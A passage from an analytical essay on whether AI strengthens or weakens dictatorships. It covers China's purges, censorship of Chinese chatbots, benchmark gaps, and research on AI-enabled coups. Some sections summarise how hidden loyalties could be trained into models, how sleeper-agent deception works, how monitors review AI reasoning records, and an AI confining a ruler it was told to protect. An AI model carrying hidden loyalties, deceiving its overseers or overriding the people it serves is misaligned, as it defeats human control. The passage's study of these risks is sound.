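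The purges have strengthened Zhang Shengmin, who oversaw the investigations and is now the only general on the commission. In late October the party's Central Committee made him a member of the Politburo. Attendance at that meeting was 74 percent, the lowest since Mao's time, according to NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026), though not everyone absent had been purged. Wuthnow writes that the purges also hit the political officers and military prosecutors who might have checked the discipline system, which leaves more power in one secretive body. He compares Zhang with Kliment Voroshilov, the political officer who helped Stalin purge his marshals and survived. But Stalin had two of his secret police chiefs shot after they had carried out purges for him, and Lin and colleagues list two leaders of the Chinese military's discipline commission among the purged or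 possibly purged. A ruler can guard against the people who watch the elite by replacing them often, but each replacement has to learn the system and may learn to use it for himself.

The purges that protect Xi may not protect his successor. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, suggests that Xi removed Zhang Youxia partly because a powerful general could have disputed his choice of heir. That would make the handover easier for Xi to arrange, but the heir would inherit a military without senior figures who could vouch for him. Still, the historical record is fairly reassuring for the party. Erica Frantz told Swissinfo that regimes survive the vast majority of autocrats' deaths, and that change is only slightly more likely where one person holds most of the power.

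### New allies from the AI industry

AI may help a leader against his old elite even if he doesn't use it for surveillance. José Kaire, a political scientist at Arizona State University, argues in his book that economic liberalization frightened the old elites of many autocracies because it enriched people outside their circle. Where those elites were strong enough to threaten a coup, the dictator placated them by repressing the newcomers. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (2026), Kaire suggests that AI could shift the balance in the leader's favor. A new source of wealth lets him recruit allies who owe their success to him, so he depends less on the old elite.

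Kaire thinks China is the most relevant case. One of Xi's closest allies leads the new Central Science and Technology Commission, and the state has promoted AI firms that follow Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent technology entrepreneurs. Kaire adds that the extent of this political control is not yet known.

Such allies would be more useful against some rivals than others. An AI executive has no troops and could not stop a general who had decided to act, but he could weaken a provincial party boss or a minister, whose influence rests on budgets and jobs that the AI industry can also provide. If his company supplied the software used to monitor the army, he would matter to the generals too, but he would also become one of the insiders Xi has to fear. Working in technology has not protected officials so far. According to Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?*, the October meeting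 confirmed disciplinary action against Jin Zhuanglong, a former technology minister, and Ma Xingrui, who had run Xinjiang, China's most closely watched region.

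## Chinese AI models under censorship

A ruler who wants to use AI first needs AI that is good enough. China is the best test of whether a closed society can build it, because it is the only autocracy whose companies come close to the leading American ones.

People who think closed societies must fall behind argue that talented researchers leave for countries where they can speak freely, and that those who stay have trouble reading foreign websites. They add that censorship leaves gaps in the text that models learn from, and that companies have to keep their chatbots from ever offending the party. Others reply that foreign data and published research still get in, and that a government can open the internet to a few laboratories while keeping it closed to everyone else.

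The loss of talent is probably the weakest of these reasons. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and that more and more of them stay there to work. Some may stay for the pay or because American visas are hard to get, but Chinese laboratories benefit either way.

### What blocking websites costs

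The best evidence on blocked knowledge comes from 2014, when China began blocking far more foreign websites around the 25th anniversary of the Tiananmen killings that June. With one short break, it kept them blocked until mid-2016. A researcher who studied this episode distinguished three things that people get from the same websites: ideas that lead to political action, data that companies use as raw material, and knowledge that leads to new inventions. The government wanted to stop the ideas, but blocking a website stops all three.

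Some Chinese companies gained from the blocking. People who cannot reach Google use Baidu, a Chinese search engine, which then gets their business and their data. Ten quarters after the blocking began, companies in data-intensive industries were earning about 26 percent more than similar Chinese companies in other industries, and the most data-intensive were earning about 50 percent more. But they did no better than their American counterparts.

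The blocking hurt Chinese researchers. The study measured article quality by citations and found a drop of about 10 to 15 percent linked to how heavily a discipline relies on earlier literature. Across all disciplines, the quality of Chinese research fell by 22 percent relative to American research. The second figure is less reliable, because Chinese universities were changing fast in those years, and a surge of new articles could have lowered the average number of citations even without the blocking. China still caught up with the United States in overall research quality despite the firewall, so the blocking seems to have slowed Chinese science without stopping it.

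Censorship gives AI companies a protected home market but worsens their access to foreign work. The study casts some doubt on the idea that Beijing will open the internet to laboratories alone. It found that the government gave special access mainly to foreign institutions that could withdraw money or staff immediately, while Chinese researchers were too scattered to bargain. But AI companies are in a stronger position than the average university department, because there are few of them, Beijing badly wants them to succeed, and companies can already lease approved lines to foreign sites.

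### Censored text on both sides of the firewall

Yang and Roberts argue that data flows both ways between authoritarian and democratic states. Text from democracies can improve repressive software, as Yang's experiment with Twitter posts suggested, and censorship and propaganda in authoritarian states can shape AI that companies build in democracies.

There is now good evidence for the second effect. Baidu Baike, the government-backed encyclopedia, has over 27 million entries, while Chinese Wikipedia has about 1.3 million. Yang reported that ChatGPT praised Mao more in Chinese than in English. A 2026 study in *Nature* found Chinese state-linked material in the text used to train AI. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Fortune* that the American models GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Clark and Kiderra, who described the *Nature* study for the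 University of California, San Diego, write that similar patterns appeared across 37 countries with varying levels of media control.

Censored text is a poor explanation for any Chinese lag in AI. American companies that want a model to speak Chinese have to train it on much the same censored internet, and Chinese companies can also train on English text. A shortage of honest Chinese writing therefore weakens everyone's models on Chinese politics, but it should do little to make Chinese models worse than American ones at programming or mathematics.

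### Models that must not offend

Unlike American companies, Chinese companies have had to follow national rules since August 2023 that require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment before release. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), tested four Chinese models and five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics. The subjects came from events that censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked each question in a hundred separate conversations.

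When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer about 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models, though two of the Chinese models did about as well as the American ones. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

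Pan and Xu then tested two explanations other than deliberate restriction. If Chinese training text caused the refusals, the models should refuse much less in English. They did refuse less, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. If the Chinese models were less capable, they should also have refused more often on harmless subjects, but most of the gap with American models disappeared on the 30 least sensitive questions. Deliberate restriction by the companies is the most likely explanation. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect, although its university origins may also explain its low refusal rate.

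Pan and Xu stress that their study is observational, and Chinese models are changing quickly. They wrote the questions in June 2023, and only one of the four Chinese models they tested dates from 2025. They also did not test whether censorship makes a model worse at other tasks. It occasionally has side effects, as when DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao. But a model can still write software even if it refuses to discuss Liu Xiaobo.

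The rules have not kept companies out of the market either. The internet regulator reported that 238 services completed the required filing in 2024. By November 2025 the total had reached 611, plus 306 apps, according to CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia.

Censored chatbots may do more harm to the government than to the industry. An official who asks one why workers are protesting may get a refusal or the party's own line, which would add to the dictator's dilemma. Anyone with a copy of the model can easily remove the refusals, though, so a ministry could have an uncensored version. Some of the censorship also happens outside the model. Ernie Bot, for example, ended some conversations with a suggestion to change the subject and then erased them. Missing knowledge is harder to fix than refusals, because a model can't describe an event missing from its training data. A ministry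 would have to train it on foreign or secret text, and officials would have to be willing to read the answers.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Most leading Chinese companies release their best models with open weights, meaning anyone can download the parameters and run the model. Leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed. The performance gap between open and closed models is therefore a rough measure of the gap between China and the United States in AI.

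Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one index. For each day from January to late May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent leading model that was not clearly better. On average, the open models were four months behind, or six if they had to have the higher score. The researchers think the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers have not seen, and because American companies do not always release their best models.

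The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a US government body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine tests, two of them private. It estimated a lag of about eight months, whereas DeepSeek's own choice of tests implied about two. The US government has a stake in this competition, but CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results. Britain's AI Security Institute measured only hacking skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. That month CAISI also published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. The newest estimate is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research.

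| Date | Measured by | Chinese or open model | Skill | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight model | Overall | 4 to 6 |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

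The two CAISI figures for GLM-5.2 come from comparing its release date with those of the American models it matched.

These numbers do not show a clear trend. UK AISI found that the lag on hacking, which it measured at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had shrunk, but Epoch's October figure is at the upper end of UK AISI's new range. Outside estimates from late 2026 also put the overall lag at 6 or 7 months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported at the end of November that it could grow to 9 months.

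Chinese state media are more optimistic. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. But a gap can look tiny on an easy test and large on a hard one. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent on one set of competition mathematics problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent. On a private test of rewriting programs in a different programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

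### Chips or censorship

Chinese companies also face an obstacle unrelated to censorship at home. Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Given that disadvantage, it is surprising that Chinese models lag by only six or seven months.

The scores also suggest that computing power matters more than censorship. If fear of offending the party or censored training text held Chinese models back, they should be weakest in subjects such as politics and history. CAISI found the largest gaps in hacking, abstract reasoning and the private programming test, which have little to do with what the party forbids. The scores are weaker evidence against the idea that blocked access to knowledge holds China back, because that would slow down researchers in every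 subject. But scientists in France and Japan can read any website they like, and their companies can buy American chips. The strongest models in all these tests are still American or Chinese, so an open society clearly also needs a great deal of money and computing power to build them.

Chinese companies also learn from American models, partly through distillation, the training of a model on the output of a stronger one. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the training data. The committee is a political body that wants tougher rules, so its judgment needs independent support.

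The ChinaTalk newsletter's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the American companies and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow them closely. It compares Chinese companies to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Distillation is one way to follow closely, but Chinese companies can also copy methods that have already worked, buy similar training material more cheaply, read researchers' blog posts or steal secrets. The estimate is uncertain because nobody has seen what would happen if all of this stopped.

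If this estimate is roughly right, it supports both sides. Work done in a freer country closes about half of the gap by which China would otherwise trail, which fits Farrell's suspicion of a hidden dependence. But Chinese companies could not follow so closely if the firewall cut them off. China blocks ChatGPT for the public, while its AI companies evidently get what they need from abroad, which is close to what defenders of the closed model said a government could do.

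The chip restrictions could still count as a disadvantage of dictatorship, since some of their supporters defend them as a way to keep autocracies behind in AI. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, as wanting to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". But the United States has also approved sales of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates, another autocracy. China faces the restrictions mainly because of its rivalry with Washington, and an autocracy on better terms with the United States might avoid them.

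### Whether months matter

Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China was far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. The question is easier for a dictator because the answer depends on whom he wants to use AI against.

A lag of several months probably makes little difference to a dictator controlling his own people. Police don't need the best language model to recognize faces. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* reports that Chinese companies have led the international accuracy rankings for facial recognition for years, partly because police contracts gave them data. Xinjiang's police made thousands of arrests with what appear to have been simple rules. A censor with an older model will let more disguised posts through, but Chinese models are much cheaper to run. UK AISI found that, on tasks both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about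 $0.28 per task and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

The cheaper models are also becoming useful for harder work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and other multi-step tasks that made Anthropic rich. A security service could use such a model to read files, search databases and write reports. Once a company has released an open-weight model, nobody can take it back, and a government can run its copy where no outsider can monitor it. In 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models from a year or less earlier. An isolated dictatorship with a modest budget and few scientists can therefore have AI that is about a year behind the frontier.

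A lag of a few months matters more against foreign enemies. Iran's regime lost its leader partly because Israel could get into its cameras and communications. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, since they can use the best closed models to find weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. A government that cannot use the best closed models is in the opposite position, because a foreign intelligence service may have better tools than it does.

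Chinese models can be far behind American ones at hacking. In April 2026 two American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, produced some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever seen. Three months later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how it and the best American models did when given 41 real flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The American models ran code of their own choosing in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3 did complete a simulated attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten. That would be enough to break into a badly defended local police database, but a ministry that relied on Kimi K3 to look for holes in its own systems could easily miss some that a better-equipped enemy would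 find.

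## AI that could replace soldiers and officials

Every system described so far helps people who already work for a regime. Iran's police could use cameras to decide whom to arrest, but people still had to make the arrests and, in January 2026, do the shooting. Transformative AI might do that work instead. The strongest argument for durability is therefore about AI that does not exist yet, and some of the best evidence for brittleness may not apply to it.

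### Three ways to take power with AI

The fullest account of the danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research organization that studies how advanced AI could change the world. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, along with robots that can fully replace soldiers. They accept that this is far beyond today's systems and that experts disagree about whether and when it will arrive. They describe three ways such AI and robots could help a small group, or even one person, seize a country.

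A leader could replace his staff with AI systems that put his orders above the law and everyone else's wishes. Forethought imagines a government that rushes to buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but don't specify which takes priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders.

Someone could also build AI that appears to serve the state but secretly serves another person. The person most likely to do this is the head of an AI company. Once AI does most of the company's research, he could order it to hide a loyalty to him in the next generation of models. Each generation would then pass the loyalty on to the next, and an army could eventually buy robots that run on these models. Forethought concedes that this would be very difficult today. It would take a lot of technical work, and the deception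 that researchers can currently train into models is crude and easy to discover.

Finally, a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a political takeover, design weapons in secret or hack an army's robots. A military in a hurry might use much the same software in most of its systems, so a few flaws could let hackers into all of them. The plotters could succeed with only part of the army. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains that soldiers want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so a coup succeeds once they all expect it to. A tenth of an automated army would be enough if it obeyed the plotters and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

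Forethought's proposals are meant to protect democracies, but the risks its report describes also apply to existing dictators. AI that obeyed only the dictator would protect him from everyone else, but a security chief or an AI executive could use hidden loyalties in AI systems, or exclusive access to them, to remove him. If one of them succeeded, the dictatorship would continue under a new ruler.

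### Soldiers who can refuse

Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, and any of them can refuse an order or stall. Forethought's example comes from a democracy, South Korea, where President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and troops entered the National Assembly. Lawmakers voted 190 to 0 to revoke the decree. The soldiers then backed down, and at least one bowed in apology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Yoon withdrew the decree within hours and later lost his office.

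Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says commanders who refused orders probably prevented a greater catastrophe. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) emphasizes disobedience by lower-ranking soldiers. *Testing Democratic Resilience*, on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect, says soldiers and police carried out the illegal orders half-heartedly and some actively resisted.

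Machines would differ most from the half-hearted soldiers. A soldier who walks slowly toward the chamber has not clearly disobeyed anyone, so he risks little, and a few hundred like him can give a parliament time to vote. Robots ordered to clear the building would probably have done so.

South Korea is an imperfect guide to dictatorships, because its soldiers could hope that a parliament and courts would back them. Iran's forces had no such hope, and they fired. But Romania's army, which also served a dictator, refused to keep using force in 1989. A ruler can choose his men carefully and pay them well, but he can't be sure what they will do until he needs them, and he might be surer of machines.

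Rulers also depend on people without weapons. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that a military government in Ghana handed power back after discontent had spread through much of society, because it could not run the country well without cooperation. He thinks sufficiently capable AI might let rulers replace the people who wouldn't cooperate.

### A state that does not need its people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this argument from coups to government in general. They think that states serve their people largely because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States that needed educated workers and motivated armies had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. They argue that autocrats in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education and the rule of law, and that this helped bring about democracy two generations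 later. A dictator whose AI did the work, fought the wars and produced the tax revenue would not have that reason to invest in the people.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a state like this to one that lives on oil. Countries that depend on selling a natural resource tend to improve ordinary people's lives less than more diverse economies do, partly because their governments can do without taxpayers. In their account, a state that earned its income from AI would have the same incentives on a larger scale. Kulveit and colleagues add that such governments can spend the income on keeping the elite and the army loyal.

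Oil states give mixed evidence for the argument. The Gulf monarchies have lasted a long time, but oil did not save Qaddafi in Libya or the Shah in Iran. In late 1978 Iranian oil workers went on strike and cut off much of the government's income. Oil had freed the Shah from depending on taxpayers, but he still depended on the workers who pumped it. A state that relied on AI would similarly depend on whoever maintained its data centers and power stations. If robots did that work too, nobody would be left to strike, but generals would still have a reason to capture the data centers.

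Paying everyone an income from AI would make people depend on the government without restoring the government's old dependence on them. An official who could stop a protester's payments would have a more powerful tool than the Henan officials who turned protesters' health codes red.

This argument shows that a ruler could neglect his people, but not that he would be safe from them or from his colleagues. The situation it describes is also distant. Labor's share of American national income has stayed at around 60 percent for more than a century, as Kulveit and colleagues point out. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A war that stopped the production of advanced chips could leave a regime with a half-automated economy, many angry unemployed people and a need for human police.

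### An AI that outlives its founder

Rulers grow old and die, and their heirs may want different things. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists aging and death among the things that have made past institutions unstable, along with foreign intervention and changes in technology or society that favor new values. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work that people can. Finnveden and colleagues argue that with AGI, someone could preserve a detailed statement of his goals perfectly and set up institutions that would pursue them competently for "at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years". Because computers can store exact copies of a file in many places, an AI official could check its orders against the founder's original text for as long as the machines ran, and a new copy of the AI could replace any official that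 drifted from that text.

A regime would need an annual risk of falling of no more than about one in 1.4 million to have an even chance of lasting a million years. Between 2000 and 2017 the average dictatorship's annual risk was 3.7 percent, more than 50,000 times higher. To reach that level, every cause of collapse would have to become almost impossible at once, including defeat by a foreign power with its own AI. A much weaker version of the claim would still be alarming, because a regime with an annual risk of 0.1 percent would have about a 90 percent chance of lasting a century.

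Ending succession crises would add less to a dictatorship's durability than one might expect, because regimes already survive the vast majority of autocrats' deaths. A founder's death has more effect on what the regime does next. The Chinese Communist Party survived Mao, then abandoned much of his economic policy, and the growth that followed probably strengthened it. An AI that faithfully carried out Mao's wishes could have prevented that change. Farrell, Newman and Wallace criticize autocracies for failing to correct their mistakes, and a founder who governed forever through AI could make that failure permanent.

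A supporter of the lock-in argument could reply that an AI can keep a goal fixed while changing its methods. An AI told to make China strong might have given up collective farming sooner than Mao's successors did. But that depends on whether the founder writes down only the goal, and dictators often become attached to methods. Xi defended zero-COVID as an achievement in itself long after Omicron had made it far less effective.

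### Which lessons would still hold

The weaknesses that the earlier cases revealed each depend on a condition, and more capable AI would affect the conditions differently.

| Lesson from today's systems | Condition it depends on | With transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fear and ambition distort the ruler's data | He relies on people with reasons to mislead him, and he needs to know what the public thinks | Weaker, but his AI may mislead him too |
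| False alarms overwhelm the police | Threats are rare, and checking an alarm takes scarce staff | Much weaker, unless the checks repeat the original mistakes |
| Citizens learn to evade the software | The police can't follow up everything odd | Weaker for behavior, unchanged for private opinions |
| Human enforcers may refuse | Force takes large numbers of people | Gone if robots replace them, not if only software improves |
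| Foreign states break in | Attackers have better tools than defenders | Still true for most dictatorships, with more at stake |

AI inspectors would have no promotion to gain from false growth figures, and they could check a factory's reports against its electricity use, deliveries and bank records. This would remove much of the distortion that officials cause. Citizens would still keep quiet about what they thought, but a ruler whose machines did the fighting and the work would have less need to know.

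He would still need accurate advice about everything else, and AI can flatter too. Forethought lists avoiding sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the qualities that government AI should have, and considers current ways of measuring such qualities insufficient. The developers of a dictator's AI would have an extra reason not to fix the problem, since fixing it would mean training the AI to contradict him. Chinese companies already train chatbots to avoid offending the party. Events would eventually expose flattery about a weapon or a harvest, but flattery about his popularity might go undetected as long as nobody could test it.

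More AI labor would make false alarms much easier to check. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system that thinks as efficiently as a human brain. In China, a system with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would flag 14 million innocent people, and a million copies could spend an hour on each of them in 14 hours. But the extra hour would help only if the records contained something that could clear the person and the reviewer had different blind spots from the system that flagged them. A million copies of one model all have the same blind spots. A ruler could use models from several companies for the checks, which would give him better answers, but he would then have to worry about more suppliers.

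With enough machines, the state could also follow up on behavior that human police have to ignore. If 3,000 people in a town left their phones at home on the day of a banned meeting, the state could send drones to all of them. Citizens could ask open-weight models, which anyone can download, how to disguise a message, but the state would have far more computing power and would control the networks. People could still hide their opinions, so a crowd might form as unexpectedly as it does now, but it would be less dangerous to the regime if the machines sent to control it reliably followed orders. Such a regime could know little about what its people think and still be durable, a possibility the brittleness argument mostly leaves out.

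Whether human enforcers remain necessary depends on robots as much as on software, because a chatbot can write an interrogator's report but can't carry a prisoner to a van. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots currently cost about $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 after mass production, though it expects them to need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. Until then, a ruler could use drones to need fewer soldiers. He could pay the remaining soldiers better and choose them more carefully, but each refusal to obey would matter more.

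A fully automated force would still depend on engineers, and one disloyal engineer could do more harm than many disloyal soldiers. If 1 percent of an army of 100,000 is disloyal, those thousand soldiers are scattered and can do little on their own. If a hundred engineers can each change the machines' instructions, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of betraying the ruler, the chance that at least one will do so is about 63 percent. Requiring several engineers to approve every change would greatly reduce the risk, as it does with nuclear weapons, but the ruler would then have to trust whoever designed the approval system.

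Foreign hacking is the weakness most likely to get worse. Israel used Tehran's cameras to find Khamenei, but an intruder in a robot army's control system could do more, turning the army against its owner or switching it off during an invasion. Better AI could also help defenders write safer software and find flaws before attackers do, so the outcome would depend on which side had the more capable models. China's lag of several months could leave it vulnerable, and most other dictatorships would be further behind or depend on foreign suppliers.

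### The AI as an insider

The most interesting reply from those who think AI will make dictatorships brittle is that a ruler who replaces his generals with AI still faces a threat from inside the regime, now from the AI itself. Harari made much the same point in his later interview.

Human plots are easy to catch because a general has to sound out his colleagues, and any of them may report him. A ruler can also normally survive one disloyal general, since the others are different people and may stay loyal. Copies of the same AI model would not have to persuade one another to join a plot, because whatever made one of them disobey would probably be present in all of them.

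Developers still do not fully control how their AI behaves. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat developed a personality called Sydney that was sometimes manipulative or hostile. It did little harm, but people wrote about it so widely that accounts of it entered later models' training data. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting can bring out similar behavior in models from other companies. A ruler who bought AI systems from several suppliers to be safe might therefore still find the same fault in all of them.

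Researchers have also deliberately built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. Forethought notes that some experts expect similar deception to arise in training without anyone intending it. If it does, someone could seize a country using AI he believes is loyal to him, then lose control of the country to the AI.

Neither example shows that an army of machines would rebel. But a ruler wants an army that does exactly what he means, and developers cannot yet guarantee this even for a chatbot. An AI ordered to keep the president safe might, for example, confine him against his will.

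Those who think AI will make dictatorships durable can reply that AI is easier to monitor than generals are. Forethought points out that AI systems reason in writing and automatically leave records, which other AI systems can search for suspicious behavior. A general's private thoughts leave no such record. This is a real advantage, but only if someone checks those records in time. Forethought expects the speed of AI to make it harder for human overseers to keep up, and most coups are over within a day or two.

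A ruler also can't threaten or bribe an AI as he would a general. Veitch, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that laws cannot control autonomous AI because it has no motives that punishment could affect, and that authoritarian states are "just as vulnerable" as democracies. His main support for the claim about authoritarian states is a comparison of AI to market crashes and pollution, which no government can keep out. The comparison is weak for machines that a government owns, because it can retrain them, delete them or cut off their power. An AI's immunity to bribes also helps the ruler, because plotters could not bribe his AI guards.

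Rewards and fear work on people even when the ruler doesn't fully understand them, because he can assume that a colonel wants to live and wants his children to do well. He can't make such assumptions about an AI whose goals he misunderstands, and an off switch is useful only if he notices the trouble in time. Forethought suggests a remote shutdown for military robots that does not rely on the AI itself, but whoever controlled it would be one of the most dangerous people in the country.

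### Who holds the keys

Very few dictators could build such machines themselves. The rest would have to buy them, and a buyer would find it hard to tell whether the robots would ultimately obey him, the manufacturer or the manufacturer's government. Forethought worries that auditors will miss a hidden loyalty if the company has more capable AI than they do. A small state that bought robot palace guards from China would have this disadvantage.

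Even if the AI had no hidden loyalty to its supplier, the supplier could influence the regime by withholding updates, spare parts or computing power during an uprising. Running an open-weight model within the country would prevent some of this, but it would not reveal what the developers had trained into the model. Automation could lead a small dictatorship to worry less about its own colonels and more about a foreign government. If that government wanted the regime to survive, it would make the regime more durable than it is now, but the regime could fall suddenly if that government changed its mind.

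A ruler with his own AI industry would have the same problem at home. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent companies, split command of it among several officials, and let no single person direct enough machines to stage a coup. These rules are meant to keep leaders from seizing power, and a dictator could adopt only some of them. He could use several suppliers and have them inspect one another's work, as dictators have long set rival agencies to watch each other. But if he split command, he would again depend on officers like those he wanted to replace. If he kept command to himself, anyone who could fake his orders could control the army.

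### The years before the machines are ready

Even if a fully automated regime would be safe, a ruler must rely on his existing army until the automation is complete. Kulveit and colleagues note that a government can't antagonize its security forces too much, because they can overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Telling them that machines will replace them seems likely to antagonize them.

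In the earlier formula, an officer does better by joining a coup when *s*, its chance of success, and *q*, his chance of being purged if he does nothing, add up to more than 1. Suppose the ruler announces that robots will take over the army in five years. An officer who expects the change to ruin him might put *q* at 70 percent. While the army is still human, *s* might be 40 percent, so the sum is 1.1 and a coup looks attractive. Four years later *q* might be 90 percent, but with robots guarding the palace *s* might be only 5 percent, for a sum of 0.95. Officers planning a coup therefore have reason to act early. Wagner's mutiny, for example, began a week before the deadline that would have ended its independence.

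AI could make these years more dangerous in other ways. Forethought expects job losses, international competition and fights over new issues to cause turmoil, and research has linked such turmoil to coups. Officers might also realize that a ruler with enough machines could do without even his most loyal supporters, so helping him would not protect them for long.

A careful ruler would not announce a plan to replace his soldiers. He could introduce drones as help for them, and many officers would welcome the drones, particularly during a war. If each step eliminated only a few jobs, no step would be worth a coup. He could also promise generous pensions, which would reduce *q* because officers who lost their commands would not be ruined, but no court could make him keep the promise.

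China's purges are the closest thing to a test of the argument that automation would provoke a revolt. Most of the country's top generals have been purged or gone missing, apparently without anyone attempting a coup. Officers can evidently face a high risk of being purged without acting, perhaps because each hopes to be spared and none dares to be the first to suggest a coup. This weakens the argument, at least where the ruler is already as strong as Xi.

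In countries where coups are common, officers have more practice at organizing them and less reason to fear the ruler. Rulers there have the most to gain from AI guards that cannot plot against them, but they would probably have to buy the guards abroad, and they are also the least likely to stay in power long enough to get them.

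## Conditions under which AI strengthens or weakens a regime

Whether AI guards would protect a ruler depends on his army, his suppliers and how secure he already is. The effect of the cameras and censorship software that regimes use now also seems to depend on circumstances. These tools helped police detain people in Xinjiang but did not prevent the uprising in Iran. Several researchers have developed theories of when such technology helps a dictator, which differ mainly in their assumptions about how much he knows and whom he has to fear.

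### Technology that helps both sides

In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, the political scientists Dragu and Lupu (2020) consider tools that both a government and its opposition can use, such as a phone network, which protesters use to organize and police use to listen in. In their model, the government decides how much effort to put into preventive repression, meaning the surveillance, censorship and early arrests that keep an opposition from organizing. At the same time, the opposition decides how much effort to put into its campaign. The government falls only if prevention fails and the campaign then succeeds. Better technology makes both efforts easier.

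Under these assumptions, better technology always leads to more preventive repression. The government represses more because it costs less, and also because it expects a better-equipped opposition to try harder. The opposition can organize more cheaply, but its efforts are more likely to be wasted, so it may try more or less than before. The danger to the government can therefore rise or fall. In the simplest version, where *t* is the level of technology, the government's chance of falling is

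*t* / (1 + *t*²)²

This is 22 percent when *t* is 0.25, peaks at about 32 percent when *t* is 0.58, and drops to 8 percent when *t* is 2. These numbers apply only within the model, but the pattern might explain why social media seemed so dangerous to dictators in 2011 and seems less so now. A technology that helps only the government makes it safer at every level. Dragu and Lupu give facial recognition as a likely example.

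In their theory, better technology never leads a dictatorship to do less preventive repression, other things being equal, even if the technology helps only the opposition. The theory is much less definite about survival, because better technology can raise or lower a regime's risk of losing power, depending on which side of the peak in risk the regime is on.

Dragu and Lupu also expect organized opposition movements to emerge less often as technology improves. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) reports that recorded incidents of public dissent in China have kept rising as digital control has grown. But many of these protests are over unpaid wages or land seizures and do not amount to an organized movement against the party.

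The players in the model know each other's costs and chances, so the ruler never misjudges his subjects. In *Political survival in autocracies in the AI era*, Félix, Duarte and colleagues criticize most economic theories of autocracy for similarly leaving out what the dictator, his allies and his opponents do not know.

### Arrests in place of handouts

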